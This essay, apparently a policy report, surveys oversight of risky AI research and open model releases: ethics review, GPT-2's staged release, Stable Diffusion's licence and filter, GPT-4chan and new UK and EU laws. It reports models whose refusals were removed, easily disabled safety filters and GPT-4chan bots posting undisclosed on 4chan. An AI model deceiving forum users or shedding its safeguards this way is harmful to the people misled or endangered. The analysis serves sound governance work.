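Most of the other checks on AI research come when researchers try to publish. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began asking authors to state their work's broader impact. It adopted ethics guidelines in 2021, then accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). The organisers of ICLR, another leading conference, screened 190 papers that had been flagged for ethics concerns before its 2023 meeting.

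A conference can persuade authors to remove a dangerous detail, but by then they have done the work and may have posted it online. Authors also have little reason to describe the dangers of work they want accepted. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) finds the same problem in grant applications, because funders' criteria mostly refer to public benefit and societal needs. Stanford's form avoids this by asking directly about harm.

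The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups, published recommendations for responsible publication in 2021. It asked authors to disclose more about the risks of their work, conferences to consider those risks in peer review, and research managers to think about consequences earlier. The Partnership can't compel anyone to follow these recommendations. OpenAI's Charter also addressed what the lab would publish, but not what it would decline to study.

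### Oversight of dangerous biology in 2026

Life scientists have more experience of reviewing dangerous work before it starts. The US has had a policy on dual-use biology since 2012, and on 20 July the United States Government (2026) replaced its existing rules. The new policy bans federal funding for research that could make a biological agent, such as a virus, more dangerous in any of several listed ways, if the result could seriously harm society.

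Before applying for funding, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project falls, or might fall, into the banned category. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work out of that category. An independent federal body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if feasible. Each year, the body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared safe.

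The policy also covers work that changes direction after it starts. A researcher whose project may have entered the banned category must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such a change can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This is a much stronger response to unexpected results than an annual update.

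Even so, the search for toxic molecules would fall outside the policy, which covers biological agents and toxins of biological origin. The company was looking for synthetic chemicals. The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part, though it applies once a lab plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had identified this weakness in earlier rules at a workshop on computational biology in April 2025. Some developers of biological AI models have taken their own precautions, such as leaving viral data out of training.

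Much of the new system is not yet operating. The government has until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy takes effect in mid-November. Institutions that receive no federal money don't have to follow the policy, but the government strongly encourages them to do so and warns that refusing may affect their chances of future funding.

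A separate international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), deals with chemical weapons. Its temporary working group on AI, whose remit included signs of misuse, produced a 120-page report with 16 recommendations, according to an OPCW presentation (2026). The recommendations are advisory, so they do not oblige a drug company to review its software.

### Can reviewers see harm coming?

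Critics of advance review argue that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. Bernstein and colleagues accept that their panel will miss things, and one researcher they interviewed found it very difficult to find flaws in their own story. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) add that approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers. They want ethics panels to examine research afterwards as well.

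Looking back at past projects would help reviewers learn which of their predictions were wrong. But an open lab still needs to decide in advance, because it can't recall a model's weights if reviewers find a problem after release.

Reviewers can sometimes identify a danger without predicting a specific use, by asking what a system would do if someone reversed its goal. That question would have exposed the danger in the drug-discovery model, which was built to avoid toxicity, and it applies equally to a model that finds software flaws to fix them. It works less well for a general language model, which has thousands of possible uses and no single goal to reverse. Several Stanford researchers wanted more specific questions of this kind because the open-ended form left them unsure what to look for.

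### Does review slow harmless work?

Any review will delay some harmless projects, and the total delay depends heavily on what happens after reviewers flag a project. In an invented example, a lab starts 200 projects a year, one of them dangerous, and its reviewers flag 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. In a typical year, they flag about 20 harmless projects along with the dangerous one. The harmless projects lose about 20 weeks in total if each flag leads to a week of discussion, and about 20 years if each flag suspends a project for a year.

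Stanford's version took fairly little work. The panel cleared 25 of the 35 seed projects without asking for a reply, and no interviewee wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said they lacked time for a heavier process. Bernstein and colleagues think trained staff could clear about half the proposals before professors see them. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme used a similar filter on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that every proposal in line for funding went through ethics review, but only serious or complex cases received an in-depth assessment.

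The American biology rules are an example of a more burdensome review. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and they remain suspended under the new policy, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy's uncertainties could make it too lenient or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said it was intended to discourage all infectious-disease research.

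Von Csefalvay fears the same outcome in chemistry. He thinks regulation would burden honest researchers without stopping a capable state. He is probably right about the state, but a lab's internal review has a smaller aim, which is to avoid doing attackers' work for them. Less capable attackers have the most to gain from that help.

A review can also suppress useful warnings. Some of the Stanford engineers opposed giving the panel a veto because they thought ethically troubling possibilities needed more study. The search for toxic molecules partly supports their view, since a panel that banned it would also have prevented the team from alerting other drug developers. A better decision would have been to allow the search but agree beforehand where it would stop, who would see the results and what the team would publish. Ekins and Urbina decided where to stop only after they had seen the list.

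### Enforcing review without a funder

Stanford's review works because researchers want the grants that depend on it. Bernstein and colleagues respond to concerns about academic freedom by saying that researchers can still look for funding elsewhere, but that also lets a determined researcher avoid the review. A volunteer collective that builds models online may have no grants to withhold.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie review to hiring decisions, and a collective could tie it to donated computing time, a place in its official code or the use of its name. Computing time gives the collective nearly as much power as a grant would over anyone who wants to train a large model, because few volunteers can pay for that themselves, but very little power over a job that runs overnight on a member's own computer. A member who disagrees with a refusal can also copy the open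 code and continue under another name.

For small jobs like these, a collective has to rely on its members to raise concerns, but the drug company's experience suggests that well-meaning experts may not think of them. Before work starts, the collective can at least have every contributor write down what the finished model could do if someone reversed its goal.

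## GPT-2: releasing a language model in stages

A general language model has no single purpose that a reviewer can reverse, so its developers can foresee only some of its uses. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights). It released the full model nine months later, after two versions of intermediate size.

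### Why OpenAI withheld the model

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media (Solaiman, Brundage et al., *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). With GPT-2, the lab could try what it had suggested a year earlier in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018): that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and share sensitive results only with a few trusted organisations.

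Toby Shevlane interviewed several of the people involved for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. A senior member of OpenAI told him that people had urged against releasing the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. That winter, in an airport, the OpenAI member used GPT-2 to generate false stories about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He sent the stories to colleagues without picking out the best ones, and his colleagues found the quality alarming.

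OpenAI also had reasons that went beyond this model. Its staff expected AI to improve quickly and wanted researchers to get used to withholding work before much more dangerous systems arrived. They also worried about being overtaken. In January 2019 Google researchers described a related system and named writing long, realistic articles as one of its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff assumed that Google would publish in the usual way and wanted to raise the risks first.

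At the start, the lab had no timetable and promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. It began calling the process a staged release in May.

| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
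| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

### What OpenAI did with the time

Delaying a release makes people safer only if someone uses the time to study the model or prepare for its release, and the developer is willing to change its plans. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to use the delay to check GPT-2 for bias, plan for misuse, and give the public time to get used to large language models.

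OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. Under its template agreement, a partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report on its work every four weeks, and had to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block the paper only on safety grounds.

Two of OpenAI's partners, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch, tested whether people would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In their first study, a person chose which samples to show, much as a propagandist would. In one group of readers, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In its August post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

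Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest versions was small enough to be due to chance. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away, and none said they thought a machine had written the story.

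OpenAI said the small gap made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning is weaker than it looks. The gap was small partly because OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter version in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May. A lab that compares each release only with the previous one can greatly increase the capability of its released models without any single increase looking large. The average score also matters less to a propagandist, who can discard the bad stories and publish the good ones.

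Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, studied repurposing directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 separately on white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. Each of the four models mostly kept to its ideology, although the white-supremacist one generated a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity. The researchers judged consistency by looking at distinctive words and grouping the texts by topic. The results show that the output resembled propaganda, but not that it would persuade anyone. OpenAI reported the finding in November when it released the full model.

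Meanwhile, OpenAI worked on detecting machine-written text. Its simple detector from May was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. By November it had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest version, but it had already said that a practical system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

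An accuracy of 95% is not enough when most posts are written by people. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also 49,500 written by people, so 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 9% would be. Fine-tuning made detection harder, and an outside detector missed most of the Middlebury team's extremist text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one network of accounts could justify a closer look.

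OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 and attributed this to the press coverage in February. The discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI saw no one writing the code to carry out these ideas, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, who often plan in public, but very weak evidence about governments and skilled criminals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They expected the staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills.

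### Other people build the model

A staged release ends early if someone else publishes an equivalent model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size version. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 had built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, to study how to detect it. They initially kept the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers. He told Shevlane he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

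That June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model of the same size. He said he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. The project had taken him about 200 hours.

OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called Leahy and described how people might misuse such a model, but Leahy still leaned toward releasing it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, then told him that releasing this model would probably do little harm, but that the field needed a custom of giving cautious developers time, because later systems would be much more dangerous. That persuaded Leahy, who didn't want to become the famous example of someone who had refused to cooperate. He turned out to have given up little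 by holding the model back. In an *Addendum* explaining his tests, he reported that it performed far worse than OpenAI's and might not even match the smallest GPT-2 at generating text.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their replica of GPT-2 in August. It generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, estimated that the computing was worth about $50,000 and said the students had no previous experience with language models. It argued that so many people could do the same that withholding the model achieved little, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. The team had emailed the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and received no reply. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger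 model whose output was easier to steer.

Google supplied free computing for the Munich and Brown projects. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work on large models trained on its chips. A cloud provider therefore had a commercial reason to help other researchers catch up with OpenAI, even if OpenAI tried to persuade them to wait.

Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's decision delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months, and calls the staged release a partial success. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models. It said it had kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

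### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several groups can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a model. Each honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm. Their estimates differ, and any one of them can act alone, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them. It may publish the model even if most of the groups correctly judge that nobody should, and even if no group is careless or malicious.

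If five groups have equivalent models whose release would do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 groups, the chance is about 88%.

If the five groups agreed to follow a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the risk would fall below 1%. Requiring unanimous consent would reduce it to one in 100,000, but the most pessimistic group could block any harmless release. Voting also protects less well if the groups all rely on the same faulty argument, because their mistakes would not be independent.

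Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups in this position give weight to one another's judgement instead of acting on their own. Leahy did roughly that when he decided to wait. He wasn't convinced that his model was dangerous, but he wanted to support cooperation. Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned, perhaps correctly, that others could build the model anyway. But if every group reasons this way, each can treat its own release as harmless because it expects someone else to release first.

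The unilateralist's curse concerns harmful releases, and nobody has shown that the Brown model was harmful. OpenAI's monitoring found no strong evidence of misuse in the months after the model came out. The episode does show that the other groups' restraint could delay the release of an equivalent model but not prevent it, since two students were enough to release one.

### The criticisms of 2019

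Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, reported that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract media attention. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

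A small gain on a test can still come with a large change in what people can do with a model. Shevlane considers GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for staged release because such coherent text was only just becoming possible. But the critics were right that the methods were ordinary, which is also why students could copy the model. Training costs have since fallen so far that by May 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). Willison also reported that when Clark looked back on the decision that year, he compared predicting the risks of AI to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

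The accusation of publicity-seeking is hard to settle, because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Researchers at the security company Endgame, which later joined Elastic, had published research that attackers could misuse. In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, they urged people to give authors the benefit of the doubt, and suggested that the author of a possibly dangerous model should be able to submit it for outside review, which would make a claim of danger easier to trust.

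The publicity worked against the delay in releasing GPT-2. Leahy told Shevlane that the air of mystery around the model made copying it more attractive, because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

Other critics objected that OpenAI had excluded the researchers best placed to find defences. Zellers told Shevlane that not releasing the model was the greatest danger, because attackers would eventually build better ones while defenders had nothing to study. OpenAI could answer that it had four partners and had published samples in May that let anyone train a detector without the full model. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, and outperformed GPT-2-based detectors of the same size. This weakens the claim that defenders needed the generator itself, at least for detection.

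Staged release doesn't resolve the complaint about who gets access. OpenAI chose its partners and negotiated with each one separately, and Solaiman and colleagues admit the process would be hard to scale. Every extra partner also increased the chance of a leak. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who receives early access. Testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would exclude them next time.

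### From smaller models to limited access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, so for most of 2019 the public could test only weaker versions of the model that worried the lab. Such tests can miss an ability that only the larger model has. By 2026, developers more often finished the model first and then widened access to it in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models offer partial access before publishing the weights, so they can look for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans. The American company Thinking Machines has taken a staged approach to releasing its open-weight model Inkling.

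A lab can begin by giving the model to vetted defenders, such as security teams that use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. It can then offer the model to the public through a hosted service, and publish the weights only if neither stage reveals a serious problem. The early stages are useful even if the lab never reaches the last one. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its closed model Mythos Preview to the general public because it was so good at finding security vulnerabilities (Schneier, 2026).

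Limited access gives better evidence than a smaller model does. But people who can only send requests to a hosted model can't fine-tune it freely, so their behaviour doesn't show what others will do with the weights. The Middlebury study was useful because the researchers could retrain the model.

The lab also has to keep the weights secret while it waits. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Serious research on a model's effects on society generally takes longer than that, at least several weeks and sometimes years.

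## Stable Diffusion and GPT-4chan: licences, filters and hosting sites

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI developed it with the software company Runway and CompVis, a university research group in Munich. They published the model's weights on 22 August 2022, soon after a leak cut short their limited release. They could no longer decide who had the model, so they relied on a licence that forbade harmful uses and a filter that checked finished images. Two months earlier, Hugging Face had tried to contain the language model GPT-4chan by blocking downloads from its site.

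### A licence that follows the model

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) is a use-restricted licence, which lets people copy, modify and share a model but forbids certain uses. The list of forbidden uses has 11 entries, including breaking any law, exploiting or harming minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. The licensors claim no rights in the images users generate and hold users accountable for them.

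Anyone who passes on Stable Diffusion, or a modified version of it, must include the licence's restrictions in their own terms and require their users to comply. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which explains a sister licence, says people can otherwise redistribute the model under any terms they like. CompVis counts a new model trained to imitate the original as a modified version.

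Suppose a games studio fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw castles and publishes the result. A hobbyist adapts the studio's model and shares the new version, and a third person uses it to make defamatory pictures of a neighbour. If the studio and the hobbyist both passed on the licence's restrictions, the third person has broken terms that CompVis wrote, despite never dealing with CompVis. If the hobbyist deleted the restrictions, the hobbyist is in breach, but the third person may never have seen or agreed to them.

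This kind of licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which rules out limits on what people use software for. Meta nevertheless attached a use policy to its Llama language models the following year.

### Who can enforce it

The copyright owners can enforce the licence, which names two of the model's researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, along with other contributors. A company that redistributes the model can enforce the terms it gives its own customers. But the neighbour in the defamatory pictures has no agreement with anyone who supplied or used the model, and would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

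The owners also have to discover the misuse, identify the user and pay for a lawsuit, possibly in another country. They are unlikely to learn what someone does with the model on a home computer. The licence reserves their right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, but they can't do that on a machine they don't control. The licence also calls the copyright permission "irrevocable" and has no clause ending it when someone breaks the use restrictions. A court might still decide that the permission doesn't cover a forbidden use, but the owners would have to argue for that.

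The licence therefore has most influence on people who have reason to fear a lawsuit. A company with lawyers will probably read the licence's list of banned uses before it builds a product. Someone who makes abuse imagery of children already risks prison, so the threat of a copyright claim adds very little deterrence.

A hosting site can act on a licence more easily than a court can. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down several models that generated audio or video of the Chinese president singing. In one case, a Hugging Face co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of separate underlying software. The site continued to host models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden. Hugging Face could cite the terms to remove a model quickly, but it did not have to apply them evenly.

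### A filter that users can leave out

The official code for Stable Diffusion came with a separate program that checked each finished picture for sexual content and blacked out any it flagged, without changing what the model could generate. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release alongside open-weight models, but note that anyone with the model can easily disable them.

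Such a filter works for users who want it. A school that offers an image generator to its pupils will keep the filter and may add a stricter one, but a person who wants the forbidden pictures won't use the filter. On a hosted service, the developers could apply it to both.

Microsoft and the chip-maker Nvidia give businesses similar advice in a joint paper. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights, and recommend that those organisations supply their own filters and access limits. This helps honest companies avoid accidents, but it does not stop users who want to remove the safeguards.

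### Abuse imagery made with open models

The worst documented misuse of open image models is producing child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, publishes the most detailed counts. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024.

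Videos increased much faster than the total. The IWF counted 3,440 in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of these, 2,230 fell into the most extreme category in UK law. The latest figures, which cover only still images, show that the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is nearly three times the monthly rate in 2025.

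The IWF figures count only what its analysts found and assessed. They leave out material that offenders keep private, and they can rise because analysts search harder. They also don't show which model made each image. Some of the material comes from closed systems. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that people have used popular chatbots to make it despite their safeguards. The figures are good evidence that the problem is growing, but they can't measure how much of the growth is due to open weights.

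The harm extends to real children. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the IWF found a web page linking to adapted models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. Offenders also sell adapted models to one another at significant profit. In 2026, children had made 420 reports to Report Remove, a British service that blocks intimate images online, about pictures of themselves that they believed someone had faked or manipulated. They made 397 such reports in all of 2025.

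### Abuse images in the training data

The developers had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset compiled by the German non-profit LAION. It contained almost six billion links to web images, with their captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied online abuse, reported that the dataset included more than 3,000 links to suspected child abuse images. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

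LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from the IWF and other child-protection groups. The replacement was safer for new projects, but LAION couldn't clean the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained on them.

The case supports one of the main arguments for openness. Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, whereas outsiders can't check the training data of most models, including most open-weight ones. It also shows that checking late can do harm. A few thousand links among billions may have made little difference to what the model could generate, but abuse images are illegal to possess, and each further copy adds to the harm to the child. LAION could have run many of the same checks before it published the dataset. EleutherAI, a research group that began as an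 online volunteer collective, later tested how well leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects a language model.

### GPT-4chan

In 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-J, an open language model whose licence listed no forbidden uses. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned it on more than three million threads from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for racist and misogynist posts. He then let bots running the model post on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI.

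Kilcher described the project in a video on 3 June 2022 and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. He also published code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. The model's documentation strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits, though Kilcher had just used it that way himself.

Hugging Face changed its response several times:

- At first it kept the model available but switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the site. In KCramer's discussion thread *Decision to Post*, Clem Delangue, the company's chief, said that the experiment was inappropriate but that the model could help researchers study hateful parts of the web.
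- On 7 June it introduced gated access, which restricted who could download the model. Fortune (2022) quotes Delangue as saying that the company had "rushed a first version" of the feature. People had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times.
- Soon afterwards it disabled downloads completely. By then the total had passed 1,400.
- It later made the block indefinite. In *Conditions for availability*, another discussion on the site, a staff member explained that the company couldn't find a licence or gate that would ensure that people used the model only for research.

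The company could have acted earlier. Kilcher had contacted it a few weeks before the release, when its gating feature wasn't ready, and staff later said they should have asked him to wait. Nobody else was in a good position to stop him. EleutherAI had published GPT-J without conditions, and Kilcher's project didn't need a grant that a review panel could withhold. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, said no ethics board for research on people would have approved the experiment. She proposed that researchers apply for access to such models and sign an agreement, as they already do for some medical datasets.

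Later that month, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, professors at Stanford, organised a public statement of protest (Liang and Reich, 2022). By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. The signatories accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but they condemned Kilcher for using his model to deceive people on a public forum. They also said that the field still lacked norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly.

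Kilcher called the project a prank and asked critics to name a harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J. This argument about marginal risk has some force, because the forum data was already public and a determined person could have made a similar model. But The Gradient points out that Kilcher had saved others the work, which had taken him about three months, and had advertised the result to a large audience. The lack of a documented victim after a few days is also weak evidence of how people would use the model later.

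Kilcher's claim about the model's benefits was weaker. GPT-4chan slightly outscored GPT-J and the much larger GPT-3 on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, a result that had impressed Hugging Face. The Gradient notes that all of these models did worse than random guessing, because the test uses common misconceptions that models learn from people. Fine-tuning may have made GPT-4chan forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, which would raise its score without making it more truthful. The model could still have helped researchers detect hate speech, but Kilcher could have sent it to those who asked, as he offered to do with the records of his bots' conversations.

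### What a hosting site can remove

A hosting site can delete a model's page, restrict downloads or suspend the person who uploaded it. This can matter a great deal because most people look for models on a few large sites. But copies may already be elsewhere. Several people put GPT-4chan on other sites, some before Hugging Face blocked it, so the block only made the model harder to find.

A ban on one site can also move models to another. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreated real people's likenesses. Users then uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The processors could influence Civitai without controlling the models because it depended on them to collect money. Their pressure had much less effect once the models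 were on a site without the same ban.

Blocking a particular model also doesn't stop people from making similar ones. A user later announced two new models in *GPT4chan Series Release*, a post on Hugging Face itself. The user had fine-tuned newer models from Meta and the French company Mistral on posts from 4chan boards other than /pol/. A site that wanted to ban these would need a rule about 4chan data in general, which would also ban models made to study that data.

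Language models that never refuse a request create the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In 2024 Hugging Face listed about 600 models whose refusals people had removed with one popular technique. WXXI News reports that the number exceeded 6,000 in 2026, as new software made the job much easier. The count understates the total because it leaves out models altered in other ways. But it measures listings rather than users, and one popular model can appear in many altered versions. The increase shows that removing refusals has become routine, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm.

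A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives. But security researchers also use such models to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that hosting sites restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. That rule would cover a model advertised for fraud, but probably not a general model whose refusals have been removed. A developer of software for removing refusals is already working to keep the software available in case sites ban the altered models.

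Hugging Face may soon have an owner with a financial interest in these decisions. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia can afford better moderation, but it also sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, so strict rules that discourage their use could reduce its sales.

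### Criminalising the adapted model

Britain already prohibited making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images of children, but had no offence covering the models that offenders adapt to make them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Tools include software, data and online services, and the offence extends to British nationals and companies acting abroad.

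The government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who adapt models specifically for abuse. A lab that publishes a general image model should therefore be safe from prosecution even if an offender later modifies it. An online service that stores an adapted model commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was when a user uploaded it and removes it promptly once it finds out. This gives hosting sites a strong reason to respond to reports, but a weaker one to search for such models themselves.

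The law could also obstruct safety testing, since a lab that checks whether its model can be adapted for abuse might end up possessing an illegal tool. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these tools for testing and other purposes. An open lab that wants to run such tests in Britain will need to make sure an authorisation covers it.

It is unclear whether prosecutors can use the offence yet. Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law, and the official online text still marked it as not in force in late July 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a guide by the law firm DWF, lists "image generators" among the changes already in force, but under intimate-image abuse, so it may be describing a different offence.

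The European Union has adopted a ban that can apply to a wider group of developers. It amended its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The ban applies from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's original proposal didn't include the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026.

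Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the ban applies to a provider if such material is the system's intended purpose, and can also apply if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. The second condition matters most for open labs. After several years of IWF reports, a developer of a capable image model would find it hard to claim that this misuse was unforeseeable.

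It is less clear how regulators will treat a model that produces such material only after an outsider has removed its filter or fine-tuned it. The ban applies to AI systems, while an open lab may publish only weights that other people build into a system. If regulators interpret the ban broadly, labs will be under pressure to make the weights themselves harder to misuse, because a removable filter might not be enough. If they interpret it narrowly, responsibility will fall mainly on whoever modified the model, and regulators will have to find that person first.

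## Llama: gated access, a leak and military use

To enforce a rule against misusing a model, someone has to find out who misused it. Gated access makes this easier because the lab gives the weights only to applicants it has approved and keeps a list of them. Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, but the weights leaked about a week later. Meta then let almost anyone download later versions, which it spelled Llama, and relied on terms that forbade military use.

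### What a gate can do

Meta offered LLaMA to researchers, government officials and members of civil society, and CyberScoop reported that the company decided on each applicant individually. A lab that does this can turn away people with no plausible research purpose and hold the others to a contract. It can mark each copy to trace a leaked file to the person who received it. It can also stop approving new applicants if early users find something alarming.

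A gate also slows the spread of a model, but every approved applicant holds a complete copy, and a single leak makes the model available to everyone. In an invented example, each recipient has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, whether deliberately, through carelessness or through theft. With 100 recipients, there is an even chance of a leak within about eight months. With 1,000, that time falls to about 25 days. A lab that wants many outsiders to study its model should therefore expect a leak sooner.

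### The LLaMA leak

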